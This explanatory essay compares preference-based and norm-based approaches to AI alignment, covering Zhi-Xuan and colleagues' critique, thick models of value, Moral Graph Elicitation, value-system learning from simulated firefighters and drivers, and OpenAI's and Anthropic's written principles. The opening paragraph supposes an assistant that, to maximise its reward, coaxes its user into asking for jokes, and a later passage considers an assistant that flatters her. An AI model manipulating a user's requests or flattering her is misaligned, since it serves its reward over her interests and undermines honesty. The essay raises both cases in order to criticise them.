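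Maximising can cause trouble even when every request is harmless. Suppose an assistant earns 3 points for a good grocery order and 5 for a good joke. If it maximises its total over the year, it has a reason to coax its user, Ann, into asking for jokes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on Thornley's agents, which have no preference about how long they run. The assistant would rank one history against another only if Ann makes the same kinds of request at the same times in both. It would still plan her groceries as well as it could, but it would have no reliable tendency to change what she asks for. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

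### Norms for a role

The third thesis has trouble with changing preferences. If Ann changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can serve her better-informed preferences. But people's preferences also change because they take up a new way of life, or because they have little and learn to want less. Their later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

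Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align the assistant with the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant allows for the possibility that it is wrong about what Ann wants. It helps her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It gives her values priority over a passing impulse, and lets those values change without steering them. If she wants to hurt somebody out of anger, it may try to dissuade her and may refuse to help.

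They argue that training on human feedback already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Annotators typically judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and rarely report which one they would enjoy. On this reading, their comparisons are data about a standard, so an annotator who likes rude answers can be wrong about what is polite, even though she can't be wrong about her own taste.

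The same distinction undermines the fourth thesis. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their combined answers may measure enjoyment, but they don't settle whether the model should reproduce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on the majority vote will learn to repeat it, so designers might give more weight to the people it harms.

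They also doubt that anyone could or would build one system to serve everybody's combined preferences. Such a system would face the computational difficulties of central planning and conflict with the commercial and national interests of every developer able to build it. They instead imagine many systems, each with norms for its own role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. The people affected would negotiate these norms, ideally on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

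If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that each group can run its own system, as long as that system hardly affects outsiders. They also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where people haven't agreed, designers could use the norms they would agree to if they bargained. But someone then has to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place, which is much like the problem that made extrapolated volition so hard to specify. Designers would most need such predictions for systems that can seriously harm outsiders, where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

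### What a preferentist can reply

A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can serve as "proxies for our values", so methods for inferring them remain useful, and an assistant still has to learn what Ann likes from her purchases and answers. The two sides differ mainly where a correctly measured preference conflicts with a standard. If Ann really prefers flattery, a preferentist assistant has a reason to flatter her, while a good assistant in Zhi-Xuan's sense would be honest with her.

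The defender could also add more to the utility function. Ann's, for example, might include Ben's happiness and a penalty for breaking promises. Economists have proposed "laundered" preferences, which leave out the effects of bias or addiction.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply that each of these repairs relies on a judgement from outside the theory, such as what counts as being fully informed or which choices were addictive. They are right, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every method needs some normative assumption, so the objection doesn't apply only to preferentists.

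Their reply about norms is stronger. In some places people bow to show respect. A designer can reward an assistant for bowing, but that reward won't help it in a country where people shake hands. An assistant that understands bowing as a way of showing respect could look for the local equivalent. A preferentist may then want to reward respect itself, but that requires a model of what respect is.

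Defenders of preference-based alignment may do best to ask how anyone could choose norms without consulting preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many existing norms are oppressive, so we can't simply adopt those. If people negotiate norms instead, they have to say what they stand to gain or lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider one form of agreement that must leave everyone better off than at a fair starting point, and the obvious way to check this is to ask people which they prefer. They lean towards a more demanding form, in which each person must receive a justification she can't reasonably reject. That gives a minority some protection against a majority's tastes, but people will also disagree about what is reasonable. The case against letting measured preferences decide the outcome is therefore much stronger than any case for ignoring those preferences.

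### Giving values a structure

Instead of listing preferences, one could write values down in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues argue that this leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which to do, and adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unpredictable side effects.

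"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed without determining what people say. Such a model should separate lasting values from cravings and fashions, represent values that people hold in common, and carry a value and its justification over to new situations. For example, it might not count "acquiring wealth" as a value, because people want wealth for the sake of something else.

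Their main case study is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a method by co-author Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. The method used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interview questions were about what people would pay attention to when choosing a good response. A preference survey would instead have recorded who wanted the chatbot to advise for or against the abortion, and a request for written principles might have produced slogans. Some people who had first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience.

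Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in a given situation. An algorithm uses the graph formed by these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures whether people accept the procedure, and a model trained on the result might still behave badly. The interviewer may also have nudged people towards milder answers. Edelman and colleagues have this worry about other methods, because it is hard to tell a user's own views from suggestions she has merely accepted. They describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical".

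### Learning several values and their weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a more mathematical structure. It has three parts:

- An *alignment function* A_v gives each option e a number for how well it promotes the value v.
- A *grounding function* collects these numbers, G(e) = (A₁(e), …, A_m(e)), and so fixes what the m values mean in a particular setting.
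- A *value system* is one person's ranking of the options on the basis of these numbers. A function f(A₁(e), …, A_m(e)) represents it, which in practice is a weighted sum.

In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Efficiency counts twice as much to this driver, so the totals are

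city: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6
motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

The motorway wins, although it is worse on the value the driver weights more heavily. According to the paper, such weights depend on the units. Calling one value "twice as important" as another is therefore meaningful only once the scales are fixed. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, so the city route would win.

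The paper tests a way to learn both parts using simulated firefighters, who act on a mixture of *professionalism* (following good practice) and *proximity* (saving lives, whatever it takes). Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter. A neural network first learned the two alignment functions from 10,000 comparisons for each value, each giving how much better one course of action was than another. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then inferred each firefighter's weights from behaviour, to within about 0.002. The result correctly predicted more than 99 percent of preferences between randomly chosen courses of action.

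Real firefighters would be harder to learn from, because the simulated ones fit the paper's assumptions exactly and the algorithm had access to their complete policies. Someone observing real firefighters would see only samples of their behaviour.

A second experiment, with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, exposed a more basic difficulty. One driver gave weights of 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, and still reproduced the driver's routes. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the routes didn't reveal which of the two the driver cared about. If the driver bought an electric car, the inferred weights might predict the wrong routes.

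*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Its algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and several sets of weights, and assigns each person to the set that fits best. With 15 simulated firefighters, the assigned weights matched 96.8 percent of individual preferences on average, compared with 92.2 percent for an earlier method. The algorithm assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. Many real disputes don't fit this assumption. One colleague may think fairness means equal workloads, while another thinks it means a balance of give and take.

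Unlike an ordinary reward function, these models let us inspect a person's values one by one. But a weighted sum is still a utility function, and it assumes that a loss in any one value can be offset by a large enough gain in any other. It would produce a definite answer for the person deciding whether to leave her democracy, even if she has none herself.

### What the laboratories write down

The companies that build the leading models mostly state their aims in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which balanced users' autonomy against the risk of harm and aimed to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. That version also described a warm and helpful default style, with guidance on adapting it. It included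 a commitment to intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions.

The parts about autonomy and an adaptable style allow for each user's preferences. The precautions against harm rest on a principle, since they can lead a model to refuse what a user wants. Intellectual freedom is also a principle, but following it usually gives users what they want.

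In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a constitution of written principles, then learns from the revisions. Users' preferences come in mainly through helpfulness, which is one principle alongside honesty and harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome the method as a step towards training assistants on standards of good assistance. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

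Edelman and colleagues count both companies' approaches as values written in plain text and say they share the weaknesses of the exam example. If such a model recommends something harmful, its designers can hardly tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or misjudged how the two fit together. A thick model of value should make such errors easier to trace, but few implementations exist to test this.

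Zhi-Xuan's proposal also says that the people affected should agree on the norms, and written principles alone don't meet that requirement. Asking the public doesn't guarantee usable answers. Edelman and colleagues mention a project that collected principles for a model's constitution from the public, and one of the results was "The AI should be fun".
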